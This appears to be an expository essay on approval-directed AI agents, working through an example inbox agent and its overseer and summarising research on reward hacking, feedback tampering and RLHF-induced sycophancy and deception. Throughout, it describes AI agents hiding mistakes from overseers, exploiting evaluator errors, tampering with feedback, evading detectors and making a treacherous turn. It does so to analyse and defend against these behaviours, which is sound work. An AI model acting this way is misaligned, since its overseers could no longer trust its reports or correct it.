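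Heavy-tailed errors can defeat a limit on how far a model drifts from its original behavior. A model can behave normally almost all the time but very occasionally produce an answer that mistakenly gets an enormous reward, which gives it a high average reward with very little drift. Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models by scoring tens of thousands of texts, and found mostly light ones. They also ran an automated search for text that one of the models overrated. A language model that produced the best text from this search 1% of the time would have raised its average reward by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of 13.35. These results are reassuring about those two models, but the search covered only short texts, and later sources of reward may behave differently.

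Several predictors can also check one another. In *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026), Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino combine models and use a small number of true scores to decide how much weight each should get, including a negative weight for a model that tends to be wrong. They report less reward hacking on visual questions and mathematics problems. They also work out how much pooling can help with yes-or-no questions. If $m$ equally good models have errors with standard deviation $\sigma_0$ and correlation $\eta$, the best combination is right with probability

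$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{m}{\sigma_0^2\,(1+\eta(m-1))}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma_0 = 1$, a single model is right 84% of the time. Ten with independent errors are right 99.9% of the time, but if the correlation is 0.5, ten reach only 91% and no number can exceed 92%. Predictors trained on the same overseer's ratings probably share many errors. Retraining the evaluator as the agent changes has a related weakness: Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, warn that the two often settle on shared blind spots.

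Any limit on optimization also limits what the agent can achieve. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove that, under certain conditions, some limit is necessary when an agent maximizes a fixed measure of outcomes. For the result to be acceptable, the information in the measure about what its designers want must be at least

$$I(r^*;\hat r) \ \ge\ \frac{D}{p}$$

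Here $D$ grows with the information needed to identify one safe outcome, and $p$ is the greatest chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. In a complicated world $p$ is tiny, so the measure must rank very many fallback outcomes correctly. They also prove that even a poor measure can do some good if optimization is weak enough.

Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that maintains an electricity grid's software and gets a higher reward for fewer outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds. It then alters the simulator so that its code still passes the tests. They contrast objectives that reward outcomes in this way with ones that judge actions directly, which their theorem doesn't cover. An approval-directed agent would leave the thresholds alone if it predicted that an engineer would reject the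 change. But if the engineer rates changes by forecasting outages, much of the difference between the two agents disappears.

### Turner's two children

Turner objects that grader-optimization gives an agent a reason to look for its evaluator's errors, whether the evaluator is a person, a learned model or a hypothetical overseer.

Turner imagines a mother whose son has been getting into trouble at school. In one version, she makes him care about working hard and behaving well. In the other, she makes him care about doing whatever she would judge to be working hard and behaving well. This second child uses a mental model of his mother to rate possible plans, then follows the plan with the highest rating.

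At first, both children study. But the mother has a crush on the gym teacher, and without realizing it she overrates plans that involve being near the gym. The first child, who chooses plans by predicting her rating, starts spending time there. As he becomes cleverer, he examines his model of her more closely and eventually finds that it gives a score of 10 million, instead of the usual 8 or 9, to drawing strange symbols on a blackboard with his head tilted at 63 degrees. The second child, who cares about working hard, could discover the same thing but would have no use for it, because drawing the symbols isn't hard work.

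This differs from deliberate persuasion because the real mother does not have to see the blackboard. Choosing a simpler goal does not help, because an agent that seeks high evaluations of how well it plants flowers has the same reason to look for errors as one that seeks high evaluations of its ethics. Turner takes this as a sign that the problem is the design rather than the difficulty of describing human values.

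Turner was about 95% confident that nobody would train an evaluator secure against an equally intelligent agent, and about 90% confident even if the evaluator was somewhat smarter than the agent. This directly challenges amplification, whose supporters expect checking a plan to be easier than producing one. Turner thinks checking stops being easier when the producer knows how the checker works and designs the plan to fool it. Elasky and colleagues didn't train any model against the judges in their debate experiments, so those experiments don't settle the question.

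Turner concedes that the problem should be fairly mild when an agent has few actions to choose from. An agent with ten options at each of 20 steps rates only ten actions at a time, whereas a planner that compares whole sequences has $10^{20}$ to consider. Suppose the predictor is badly wrong about one action in 10,000 and gives it a top score. The chance that a random set of options contains at least one such action is 0.03% for three options, 1% for 100 and 63% for 10,000. Arthur is therefore fairly safe when it chooses between three ways of handling an invoice. But if an action can be three paragraphs of English, Turner expects a clever agent to find seriously harmful ones that score well.

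A correspondent pointed out that an evaluator could rate a single approved plan 1 and every other plan 0, which leaves nothing to exploit. Turner agreed but replied that people want capable agents to come up with plans they couldn't have specified themselves.

### Shah's reply and the problem of definition

Rohin Shah accepted that an agent might exploit its evaluator, but he did not accept this as a reason to prefer instilled values, because those can be wrong too. A mother who tries to instil a love of hard work might produce a child who loves a challenge, enrols in harder and harder courses and gets worse grades. Developers who want a machine to value diamonds might accidentally reward it for making pictures of diamonds, and a clever machine would then use all its intelligence to make pictures.

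Turner answered that values can be imperfect without leading to disaster. People love their mothers imperfectly and still treat them well, because they aren't searching for situations where that love goes wrong. But when an agent searches widely for highly rated actions, one bad error in the evaluator can be enough to make it fail. Shah replied that an evaluator doesn't have to be perfect either, only good enough that the particular agent using it can't exploit its errors.

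Late in the exchange, Turner summarized the disagreement, including a guess at Shah's views:

| Task | Turner's view | Shah's view, as Turner understood it |
|---|---|---|
| Make an agent that seeks high evaluations | Very, very hard | Hard |
| Make the evaluations lead to good results | Extremely hard | Very hard |
| Make an agent that acts on instilled values | Moderate to hard | Hard |
| Make those values lead to good results | Hard | Hard |

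On this account, both thought evaluations were the harder target to get right, and the dispute was largely about how much harder.

Turner and Shah also disagreed about what counts as a grader-optimizer. Turner had sketched a program for an agent that values diamonds. The agent proposes changes to a plan, predicts their consequences and keeps a change if the part of it that values diamonds scores the new plan higher. Shah thought this looked just like an agent that optimizes the output of an evaluator. If so, the definition covers ordinary planning, and the argument gives no reason to prefer one design over the other.

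Turner admitted he had no exact definition, but said the two agents would think of different plans. An agent that has learned to seek high scores from its diamond evaluator might propose studying the evaluator's code, while one that has learned to make diamonds would propose things to do with diamonds. Shah agreed that such a difference could exist, but noted that it comes from how training shaped the agents, which the argument about designs had left out.

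Shah's objection weakens Turner's general rule, but the worry about Arthur remains. Arthur explicitly takes the action with the highest predicted rating, so any error in the predictor can affect its choice, whether or not we call it a grader-optimizer. Turner's criticism applies less clearly to a MONA agent, because it concerns what a trained agent aims for, not the use of ratings in training. A MONA agent may come to value useful steps for their own sake, but it may also learn to seek approval, and its training can still reinforce whatever the overseer overrates.

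### A careless overseer and a faulty predictor

In his 2014 essay on Arbital, Christiano argued that mistakes in an approval-directed design would usually cause poor performance rather than hostility. If Hugh, the overseer, rated actions carelessly, Arthur, the agent, would be careless too, and someone would soon notice unless Hugh deliberately approved of hiding the problem. Christiano thought the same might sometimes be true if Arthur reasoned incorrectly about Hugh.

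The two cases differ when Arthur handles the disputed invoice. Suppose that when Hugh is careless, each rating he gives is halfway between 0.5 and the rating he would give if he were careful. In the last column, Hugh is careful, but the predictor has wrongly learned that he likes anything that reduces the email he gets.

| Action | Careful Hugh, good predictor | Careless Hugh | Careful Hugh, faulty predictor |
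|---|---|---|---|
| Ask whether to contest the invoice | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Pay it | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Send the supplier's mail to spam | 0.02 | 0.26 | 0.90 |

If the predictor wrongly gives the spam filter the highest rating, Arthur, the agent, will create it every time the option comes up. Hugh, the overseer, may not notice for weeks, because the filter hides the evidence from him. This can happen without Hugh ever approving of hiding anything. If Hugh is careless instead, his ratings of the options move closer together, but Arthur still asks him. If he were more careless, Arthur might choose something mediocre.

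Even so, this error is less dangerous than a wrong goal. If Hugh asks where the supplier's emails went, the predictor still correctly gives a high rating to answering honestly, and if he says to remove the filter, it gives a high rating to removing it. An agent whose goal was a quiet inbox would have reason to oppose both. One defender of the design argued similarly in an online discussion that errors in predicted approval should make an agent worse at its job, because nothing has selected its behaviour for success at some long-run aim. This is a good argument when mistakes are isolated and reversible, but not when the overrated action is deleting the only copy of an archive.

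Shah claims that small errors in approval rarely encourage catastrophe. This needs qualifying, because errors that are small on average can include a very large one. Heath's agents were trained only briefly, so they provide little evidence either way.

Yudkowsky's objection concerns a predictor that gets "utility" slightly wrong. Such a predictor would misjudge many actions in the same direction. It might overrate the irreversible plan and underrate asking Hugh first. Arthur would then also lack the accurate ratings that would have led it to correct the spam filter.

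Christiano expected predictors to avoid such errors because he thought a wide range of behaviour around the ideal was good enough, such as asking the user what to do and not manipulating them. An agent that starts anywhere in that range should eventually reach the ideal, because the user can keep correcting it.

Ryan Carey, another researcher in the discussion, accepted this for agents that choose from the range of things people normally do. But an agent that searches for the highest predicted approval can leave that range and find an extreme action that the predictor overrates. Carey mentioned quantilizing as an alternative, in which the agent picks at random from, say, the best-looking 1% of the actions a person might take. The agent is then at most 100 times as likely as a person to take any given action. If people take a harmful action one time in a million, a quantilizer takes it at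 most once in 10,000 choices on average, however highly the predictor rates it. An agent that always picks the highest-rated action might take it every time.

A quantilizer's protection depends on its starting distribution and cut-off, and Turner doubted that anyone would know how to choose them for a powerful agent. A distribution based on what an ordinary person would do may not include the plan that a designer wants the machine to discover. The protection is also limited when a quantilizer makes millions of choices, because even rare harms then become likely.

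### Whose ratings the agent predicts

A predictor could also accurately predict the ratings of the wrong overseer. Christiano considered what would happen if designers mistakenly specified someone other than Hugh, the intended overseer. If that other overseer were intelligent and had different aims, it would have reason to approve of actions that looked sensible to Hugh, because otherwise Hugh would find the mistake and fix it. The agent would seem well behaved until Hugh could no longer stop it, and then its behaviour would change, which researchers call a treacherous turn. Christiano thought that a bad description of Hugh was unlikely to pick out another mind as capable as Hugh, and would probably produce a useless agent instead. He thought the risk was greater for the version that learns from examples.

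In that version, "approval" can come to mean whatever number someone later enters for an action. A very capable predictor might consider the possibility that its world is a simulation and that the people running it will enter the number. It would then average Hugh's rating with theirs. Suppose Hugh would rate a safe action 0.8 and a harmful one 0.1, while the simulators would give them 0 and 1. If $s$ is the probability that the simulators control the rating, Arthur takes the harmful action when

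$$0.1(1-s) + s \;>\; 0.8(1-s)$$

which means $s$ must exceed 41%. If Hugh were almost indifferent and rated the actions 0.60 and 0.58, 2% would be enough. Without an upper limit on ratings, simulators could enter 1,000 for the harmful action, and in the original case a probability of 0.07% would then outweigh Hugh's disapproval.

Checking Arthur's predictions against Hugh's ratings wouldn't necessarily reveal the problem. Simulators who wanted to influence Arthur could give the same ratings as Hugh for every ordinary action and a different rating only for the action they cared about. Christiano suggested giving the agent further facts about approval along with the example ratings, which could help tie "approval" to Hugh himself. An agent that can answer a question about what Hugh would say is also less vulnerable to this kind of influence than one that predicts the next number in a file,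 provided it interprets "Hugh" as the real person. The worry is speculative, since it requires a predictor that gives such hypotheses enough weight to affect its actions, and a model that learns to rate replies to a supplier may never form them.

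## How the agent could influence the overseer

Even an agent that predicts ratings accurately can choose bad actions if its actions influence those ratings. How much the agent gains by influencing its overseer depends on when the overseer gives the rating.

Suppose Arthur, the inbox agent, has paid a supplier's invoice twice and now has to send Hugh, the overseer, a weekly report. Arthur could send a plain report that mentions the mistake and offers to ask for a refund, or a soothing one that describes a smooth week and leaves out the second payment. If Hugh knew the facts, he would rate the plain report 0.8 and the soothing one 0.1.

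### A rating that nobody gives

Under Christiano's original rule, Arthur predicts how Hugh would rate each report if he considered it at length. The real Hugh hasn't read either report when Arthur chooses, so any later effect on his mood or beliefs can't change the prediction. Arthur predicts a rating of 0.1 for the soothing report, so he sends the plain one.

This depends on what the imagined Hugh knows. Christiano's wording specifies a Hugh who understands the situation, including the second payment. If the prediction is instead based on a Hugh who sees only the text, the soothing report might score 0.85, because the imagined Hugh is as easy to soothe as the real one. Arthur's report would then score higher because of influence that has happened only in Arthur's prediction.

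### A rating given after reading the proposal

In the two-learner protocol, the real Hugh reads and scores a small sample of the proposed actions. He might read a draft of the soothing report before Arthur sends it. Reading the draft can influence his score, though the report's later effects cannot.

Christiano admits in *Abstract approval-direction*, on Arbital, that a system that learns from an overseer's ratings has an incentive to manipulate them whenever a person looks at its actions. He writes that its actions will be "optimized so that merely viewing them will distort the human's judgment", and adds that some AI safety researchers consider this a deal-breaker. MONA leaves the agent with a similar incentive, and such an incentive led the loan agent to sway a frozen model through the tone of its summaries.

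Arthur learns to act as though Hugh will review every action, so reviewing only 1% of them doesn't weaken the incentive. If Hugh rates soothing drafts 0.85 and plain ones 0.8, Arthur learns to write soothing reports every week, even when nobody reviews the draft.

When Christiano set out the protocol, he distinguished between deception that the review process can recover from and attacks that it can't. The process can recover if the agent leaves out the second payment, because the fault-finding learner, or another agent that Hugh consults, can point to the bank record before he gives his score. It can't recover from a threat against Hugh, or from an attack on his computer that registers approval before he can consult anyone. Christiano said it was unclear how well the proposal would resist such attacks once the agents were much more intelligent than their users.

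Christiano's main defence is the AI assistants that Hugh consults during the review, some of them about as able as Arthur. They should catch an omission if at least one of them finds the second payment and mentions it. The defence is less convincing against a draft that causes harm as soon as someone opens it. Assistants could read the draft first, but Arthur could then write it to influence them, which is much the same problem that led Christiano to drop the watchdog.

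Another defence is imitation. An agent that learns to write the report Hugh would have written gains nothing by pleasing him, since nobody rates the result. But imitation works poorly on tasks that AI can do better than people, or can do only in a very inhuman way. Christiano noted that researchers had used imitation where it happened to work well and had hardly explored these harder cases.

Hugh could also rate Arthur's reasoning, so that Arthur avoids looking for ways to get undeserved ratings. The 2014 essay on Arbital describes such an agent as seeking approval for approved reasons. But standard training adjusts a model's internal workings to improve its outputs, and Christiano left open whether feedback could shape the reasoning itself.

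### A rating given after the action has taken effect

When Arthur learns from examples, it learns to predict whatever ratings Hugh will later enter. Christiano nevertheless says that Arthur will not try to manipulate those ratings, because it only compares the estimates for its present options. Christiano adds that these estimates depend on Arthur's predictions about itself, because what Hugh does later depends on what Arthur does now.

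The remark in brackets matters when an action would change its own rating. Suppose Arthur sends a report on Monday and Hugh rates both versions on Friday. If Arthur sent the plain report, Hugh knows about the second payment and gives the soothing version 0.1. If Arthur sent the soothing one, Hugh knows of no mistake and gives it 0.9. Assume that the plain version gets 0.8 in either case. If $p$ is the probability Arthur assigns to sending the soothing report, that report's expected rating is

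$$0.1(1-p) + 0.9p = 0.1 + 0.8p$$

This is higher than 0.8 only if $p$ is above 7/8. If Arthur expects to be candid, it predicts a rating near 0.1 for the soothing report and sends the plain one. If it is almost sure that it will send the soothing report, it predicts a rating near 0.9 and sends that. In both cases, Arthur's expectation leads it to do what it expected. Christiano is therefore right that Arthur doesn't seek influence, but a habit of misleading Hugh could sustain itself once it had formed.

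Arthur does worse if it predicts the rating the soothing report would get *if Arthur sent it*. That rating is 0.9 whatever Arthur expects to do, so Arthur always sends the soothing report. Christiano's rule doesn't use this prediction, but a predictor trained on ordinary data will learn to make it, because people mostly rate things that have happened. Nearly every rating of a soothing report comes from a week when Hugh received one, so the predictor will learn 0.9.

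### Rating a different action from the one taken

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposes a way to break this link. At each step, the agent draws one action to carry out and independently draws another, the query, for the overseer to rate. Training then makes the agent more or less likely to choose the query action, depending on its rating. For example, Arthur sends Hugh one report, and Hugh rates a separately drawn draft, which may or may not be the same as the report he received.

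Ideally, a human overseer would rate every action before the agent carries it out, so that no action could affect its own rating, but this would take too much of the overseer's time. Decoupling has a similar effect and lets the overseer give ratings later.

Let $\delta(s,k)$ be the overseer's true approval of query $k$ in situation $s$, and let $c_{s'}$ be the distortion in the situation $s'$ that the agent's actual action leads to. The agent observes the sum of the two. If $\pi(k \mid s)$ is the probability of drawing $k$, the average training update is proportional to

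$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k)+c_{s'})\,\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c_{s'}]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big]$$

Here $\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)$ is the direction of adjustment that makes $k$ more likely. The last two expectations separate because the agent draws its action and its query independently. The second is always zero because the probabilities add up to 1, so making one query more likely makes others less likely. The distortion makes individual updates noisier but doesn't push training in any direction on average.

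Suppose the soothing report puts Hugh in such a good mood that he adds 1 to whatever he rates next, and Arthur currently sends each report half the time:

| What Hugh rates | Plain report | Soothing report |
|---|---|---|
| Either report, uninfluenced | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| The report he received | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| An independently drawn report, on average | 1.3 | 0.6 |

Training favours the soothing report when Hugh rates the report he received. If he instead rates a report drawn independently of that one, his good mood raises both reports' average ratings by 0.5, so the plain report keeps its 0.7 lead.

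The proof requires the distortion to be the same whatever the overseer rates. Hiding the second payment violates this assumption, because it raises the soothing report's rating and leaves the plain report's rating at 0.8. Uesato and colleagues call such actions self-aggrandizing and acknowledge that their assumption is too strong for many real settings. They suspect that decoupling may still work if the agent rarely takes these actions. The Friday example supports this. With independent draws, the soothing report's average rating is again 0.1 + 0.8$p$, where $p$ is now how often Arthur sends it, so training moves away from it unless Arthur sends it more than 7/8 of the time. Without decoupling, training favours the soothing report from the start, because it is rated 0.9 and the plain report is rated 0.8.

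The method also assumes that the overseer's undistorted ratings are accurate, so it doesn't help if Hugh is honestly mistaken. Rohin Shah, in the Alignment Newsletter, considers the demand on the overseer fairly weak. In Shah's example, an assistant could overwrite the file that stores its user's satisfaction scores. The user only has to see that this wouldn't make the assistant more useful, and doesn't have to recognise it as tampering or penalise it. However, the user has to judge actions that never happened, which Uesato and colleagues expect to be harder than judging ones that did.

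### Apples and movable scores

Uesato and colleagues tested decoupling in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The world stores the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks, and the agent can change the feedback by moving them. A network trained on the true rewards supplied the approval, and it was not designed to detect or punish tampering.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
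|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary RL with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| RL with feedback it can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the bottom row had no reason to move the blocks, so its 6% is a rough measure of accidental tampering. The better decoupled agent matched that rate. Most of the improvement over ordinary RL came with the switch to approval and a one-step horizon, before decoupling was added. The approval agents without decoupling didn't seek out the blocks, but they exploited any they came across while collecting apples. The approval also included foresight from the true rewards, so the comparison with ordinary RL doesn't isolate the effect of the horizon.

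When Uesato and colleagues added the detector to the agent that couldn't alter its feedback, tampering fell from 6% to 2%. An agent that could profit from tampering eventually learned to evade the detector, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without triggering the detector's shutdown. This supports removing the incentive to tamper as well as looking for tampering.

Each episode started with the blocks back in place, but Shah points out that real tampering may be permanent. Decoupling avoids reinforcing a tampering action after the agent has tried it, but this helps little if one attempt does irreparable damage. Shah is more hopeful about future systems that reason about their incentives, since they might never try the action.

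*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) describes a later method in which the agent checks a new experience before learning from it. The agent forecasts how it would behave if it learned from the experience and how it would behave if it didn't, then scores both forecasts by its current values. If learning from the experience would lower the score, the agent discards it. In one test, a switch made worthless rocks appear valuable, and the agent rejected the experiences that would have taught it to collect them. Across four grid worlds and three simulated-robot tasks, the method performed about as well as training on the true reward. The agent needs some initial experience that is free of hacking, so the method couldn't help if Hugh had been misled from the start of Arthur's training.

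### Users who reward bad advice

The experiments with apples had no person to persuade. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. They used four kinds of conversation: therapy-like talks, bookings, political questions and advice about risky choices. The main model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training. The same model played the users, but GPT-4o-mini supplied the ratings in the conversations about risky choices.

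Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. Models encouraged users' harmful habits, agreed with extreme political views and claimed that failed bookings had gone through. In the therapy conversations, Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of users likely to reward bad advice. The model learned to recognise those users from their background and treated nearly everyone else properly. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model.

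The conversations lasted only one or two turns, so a short horizon didn't prevent any of this. In exploratory runs with up to ten steps, training was unstable and harmful behaviour didn't increase much further.

Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. Adding safety examples, even when they made up 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harm but improved the models' scores on safety tests. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking task, though, the model trained on the filtered data stopped lying about failed bookings and learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to detect.

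Williams and colleagues also had one of the therapy models write out its reasoning. The model almost always justified harmful advice as being good for the user, though the written reasoning may not reflect how it chose that advice. This is a problem for the proposal that Hugh should approve of Arthur's reasoning, because the stated reasons might look acceptable even when training on ratings had produced the harmful behaviour.

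No real users took part, and Williams and colleagues call the feedback in the risky-choices conversations unrealistic. They also expect paid raters to be harder to exploit than users, because a model usually has no information about the rater who will judge it. Hugh is more like a user in this respect, because Arthur's predictor is meant to learn what he in particular approves of and could also learn his weak points.

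### Raters who accepted wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge models' output before and after RLHF, on questions about long stories and on programming problems. For the stories, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer and the argument for it. For the programs, ten students had ten minutes to judge each one and could run tests. The raters earned more for correct judgements.

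| Task and source of reward | Change in how often raters approved | Wrong outputs that raters accepted, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model for this task | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The outputs were hardly more correct than before. Raters spent at least as much time on them, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. The trained models gave more consistent arguments and more convincing false evidence for wrong answers. Their programs were harder to read and could pass the raters' own tests despite being wrong.

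A re-examination two years later casts doubt on the cause. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training code had cut the stories so short that 86–88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model didn't see the story at all and could reward an argument only for sounding plausible, so the model couldn't learn to answer correctly.

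Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the general reward model with full stories, a newer language model and other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original. When they shortened the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They also found that the code had cut short about a third of the programming problems, but they didn't retrain the programming model or repeat the human study. The original paper's first author told them that the reward model wasn't given the full story because human judges in earlier work hadn't seen all of it either.

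The human results still show that people accepted more wrong answers from these particular models, but they are much weaker evidence that ordinary RLHF produces such models. Chandna and colleagues agree that training on human feedback can reward a model for misleading people, and say this has happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback. The faulty set-up is still informative about approval-directed agents, because a reward model without the story is like Hugh rating a report without the bank record. In both cases the evaluator can't check the claims, so training can reward only how convincing they sound.

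### Audiences, shoppers and flattery

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. An audience of 20 simulated people chose between two messages, and the model learned from the one most of them preferred. Another model checked the messages for misrepresentation, disinformation and other harms. In 18 of 20 comparisons, these harms were more common in the trained models' messages than in the untrained models' messages, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful.

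The percentage increases make some changes sound larger than they are. Disinformation in one model's social media posts rose by 188.6%, from 1.7% of posts to 4.8%. In the other model's posts, it fell from 7.8% to 5.5% after the same training. El and Zou checked one of the sales results with real people, who preferred the trained model's product description in 520 of 925 cases. This confirms that the training made the descriptions more appealing to people, but it doesn't show that deception was the reason.

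Liang and colleagues found that their shopping assistants earned high ratings while customers bought unsuitable products. They saw the same gap between approval and benefit with restaurant recommendations and advice on courses.

People often seem to reward agreement. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes an analysis of preference data from the AI company Anthropic, in which matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred. Raters sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one. Approval training may not be the only cause of sycophancy. Some researchers have found it in models before such training, though others couldn't reproduce this with different models.

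Flattery also changes the people who do the rating. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which people rated sycophantic answers as higher in quality and were more willing to use the model again, although talking to it had made their attitudes more extreme and more certain. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) describes another in which sycophantic AI made people less willing to repair their relationships. An overseer who becomes surer of his views after each agreeable report is likely to rate the next one highly too.

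A more knowledgeable overseer may be no harder to deceive. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people who know a lot about AI, or use it often, are just as likely as other people to be deceived by it. The report also warns that training models to give true answers can instead reward deception that is harder to detect.

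## Whether a predicted rating reflects what the overseer wants

Arthur can choose badly even if it predicts every rating correctly and does nothing to influence Hugh, because "Hugh's approval" can mean several things, and none of them is the same as what is good for Hugh.

Say Hugh's brother emails to ask for a loan of $20,000 to save his restaurant, and the two have quarrelled about money before. The best reply depends on what Arthur goes by:

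| What Arthur goes by | Best reply | Why |
|---|---|---|
| What Hugh says on reading the email | Refuse, and list the earlier debts | He is angry |
| What he would say after a few hours | Lend half, with a written agreement | He has calmed down and checked his savings |
| What he would say after years of reflection | Refuse, and give the $20,000 to a malaria charity | He now thinks that strangers' lives matter more than a restaurant |
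| What is good for Hugh | Give $5,000 and ask for nothing back | Any debt would end the friendship, and he would miss his brother more than he expects |

An agent that learns from quick ratings will send the angry refusal, while Christiano's original rule leads to the loan. A few hours of thought bring Hugh closer to the small gift, but years of thought take him away from it, because he no longer gives his own happiness much weight. He may be right to weigh it so little, since what is good for Hugh isn't always what he ought to do.

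In all these cases Hugh is judging the same email, to be sent tonight, and only the time he spends thinking changes. *act-based = based on short-term preferences-on-reflection* illustrates this with the chess program AlphaZero. Its long-term preference is to win, its short-term preference is the move its network suggests at once, and its short-term preference on reflection is the move it picks after a long search. Arbital's *Act based agents* describes approval-directed agents as serving their users' short-term preferences, which leaves open how much reflection to include. More reflection is better for AlphaZero because winning means the same thing before and after the search, whereas Hugh's idea of a good result can change while he thinks.

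### How long Hugh should think

Christiano's 2014 essay on Arbital gave Hugh only a few hours to think because longer thought might change his priorities or convince him that he was in a simulation. If Hugh seemed to have spent a thousand years at one desk, he would have good reason to suspect a simulation, and he would be right, since this Hugh exists only in Arthur's prediction. He might then stop caring about the real world and rate actions with something else in mind, which would make his ratings of little use to the real Hugh.

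Christiano faced a worse version of this problem in his earlier work on indirect normativity. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and means specifying what is good by describing how to find out. Christiano's proposal involved what he calls a "truly outlandish process of reflection". Someone who rates one action at a time can stop reflecting much sooner. Arthur can predict a few hours of Hugh's thought more easily, and Hugh has less time to follow an idea that nobody anticipated.

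A few hours is long enough for Hugh to calm down and check his bank balance, but probably not to correct a mistake that everyone around him shares. A slaveholder in 1790 would probably have approved of much the same things after an afternoon of thought. People who did turn against slavery often needed years of argument.

Christiano's answer is to improve the overseer in small steps, as in bootstrapping. He expects the overseer to become wiser while keeping the same values. This is hard to reconcile with his worry that long reflection changes a person's priorities, because small changes can add up. If each new overseer changed a random 1% of the ratings, only about 60% would be unchanged after 50 steps, and Hugh, the original overseer, would have approved the first step without ever judging the fiftieth.

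Whether a change in values is growth or corruption depends on who is judging. Byrnes (2026) describes a dilemma for designers in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*. If they lock in a present value, such as the belief that torture is bad, they prevent moral growth and make the system brittle when technology and understanding change. If they don't, they can't work out what the AI will eventually want. Byrnes finds both options unacceptable but leans towards leaving values open, because human society already works that way.

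Arthur's predictions can change as Hugh does over the years, so the main drawback of limiting Hugh to a few hours is delay. The delay matters little for an email to his brother, but it could matter a great deal for a decision that nobody can undo. Hugh would do better to approve of waiting in that case.

### Whose approval counts

So far Hugh has been the only overseer. Suppose he runs a firm with two partners, Ines and Omar, and all three rate Arthur's options. A customer wants to place a large order that would mean working weekends, and Arthur has to accept or decline it. Hugh and Ines each rate accepting at 0.6 and declining at 0.5, while Omar rates accepting at 0.5 and declining at 0.6. The average is 0.57 for accepting and 0.53 for declining, so Arthur accepts.

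Omar can reverse this by exaggerating. If he rates accepting at 0 and declining at 1, the averages become 0.40 and 0.67. He can also win without exaggerating by rating more often. A predictor that learns from pooled ratings, without knowing who gave them, tends towards an average weighted by how many each person supplied. If Omar gave ten times as many ratings as either partner, the averages would be 0.52 for accepting and 0.58 for declining. Designers can give everyone equal weight or count votes instead, but Christiano's rule doesn't specify which.

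The problem grows with the number of users. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* says that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week in spring 2025, and that no single default personality could suit them all. The company planned to let users choose from several personalities and was exploring ways to collect "broader, democratic feedback" on the default.

Letting each user choose settles many disagreements between users, but it leaves out people who are affected by the answers and never rate them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Each person was randomly assigned either a sycophantic version, which affirmed users' actions about as often as commercial models do, or a non-sycophantic one. People who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves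 about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality and were more inclined to use it again.

These users were presumably honest about liking the answers. If the advice was bad, though, much of the harm fell on a friend or relative whom nobody asked for a rating. The sycophantic chatbot was also less likely to mention that person or their point of view. Similarly, Hugh's ratings protect his brother only to the extent that Hugh considers him when rating.

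Cheng and colleagues also tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who was at fault. They chose posts where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. A model that had to please the voters instead of the writer would have had an incentive to answer differently.

### The GPT-4o update

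The best-known commercial case of sycophancy began on Thursday 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. It finished the release the next day. The new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). By Sunday the company could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's system prompt. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

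The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

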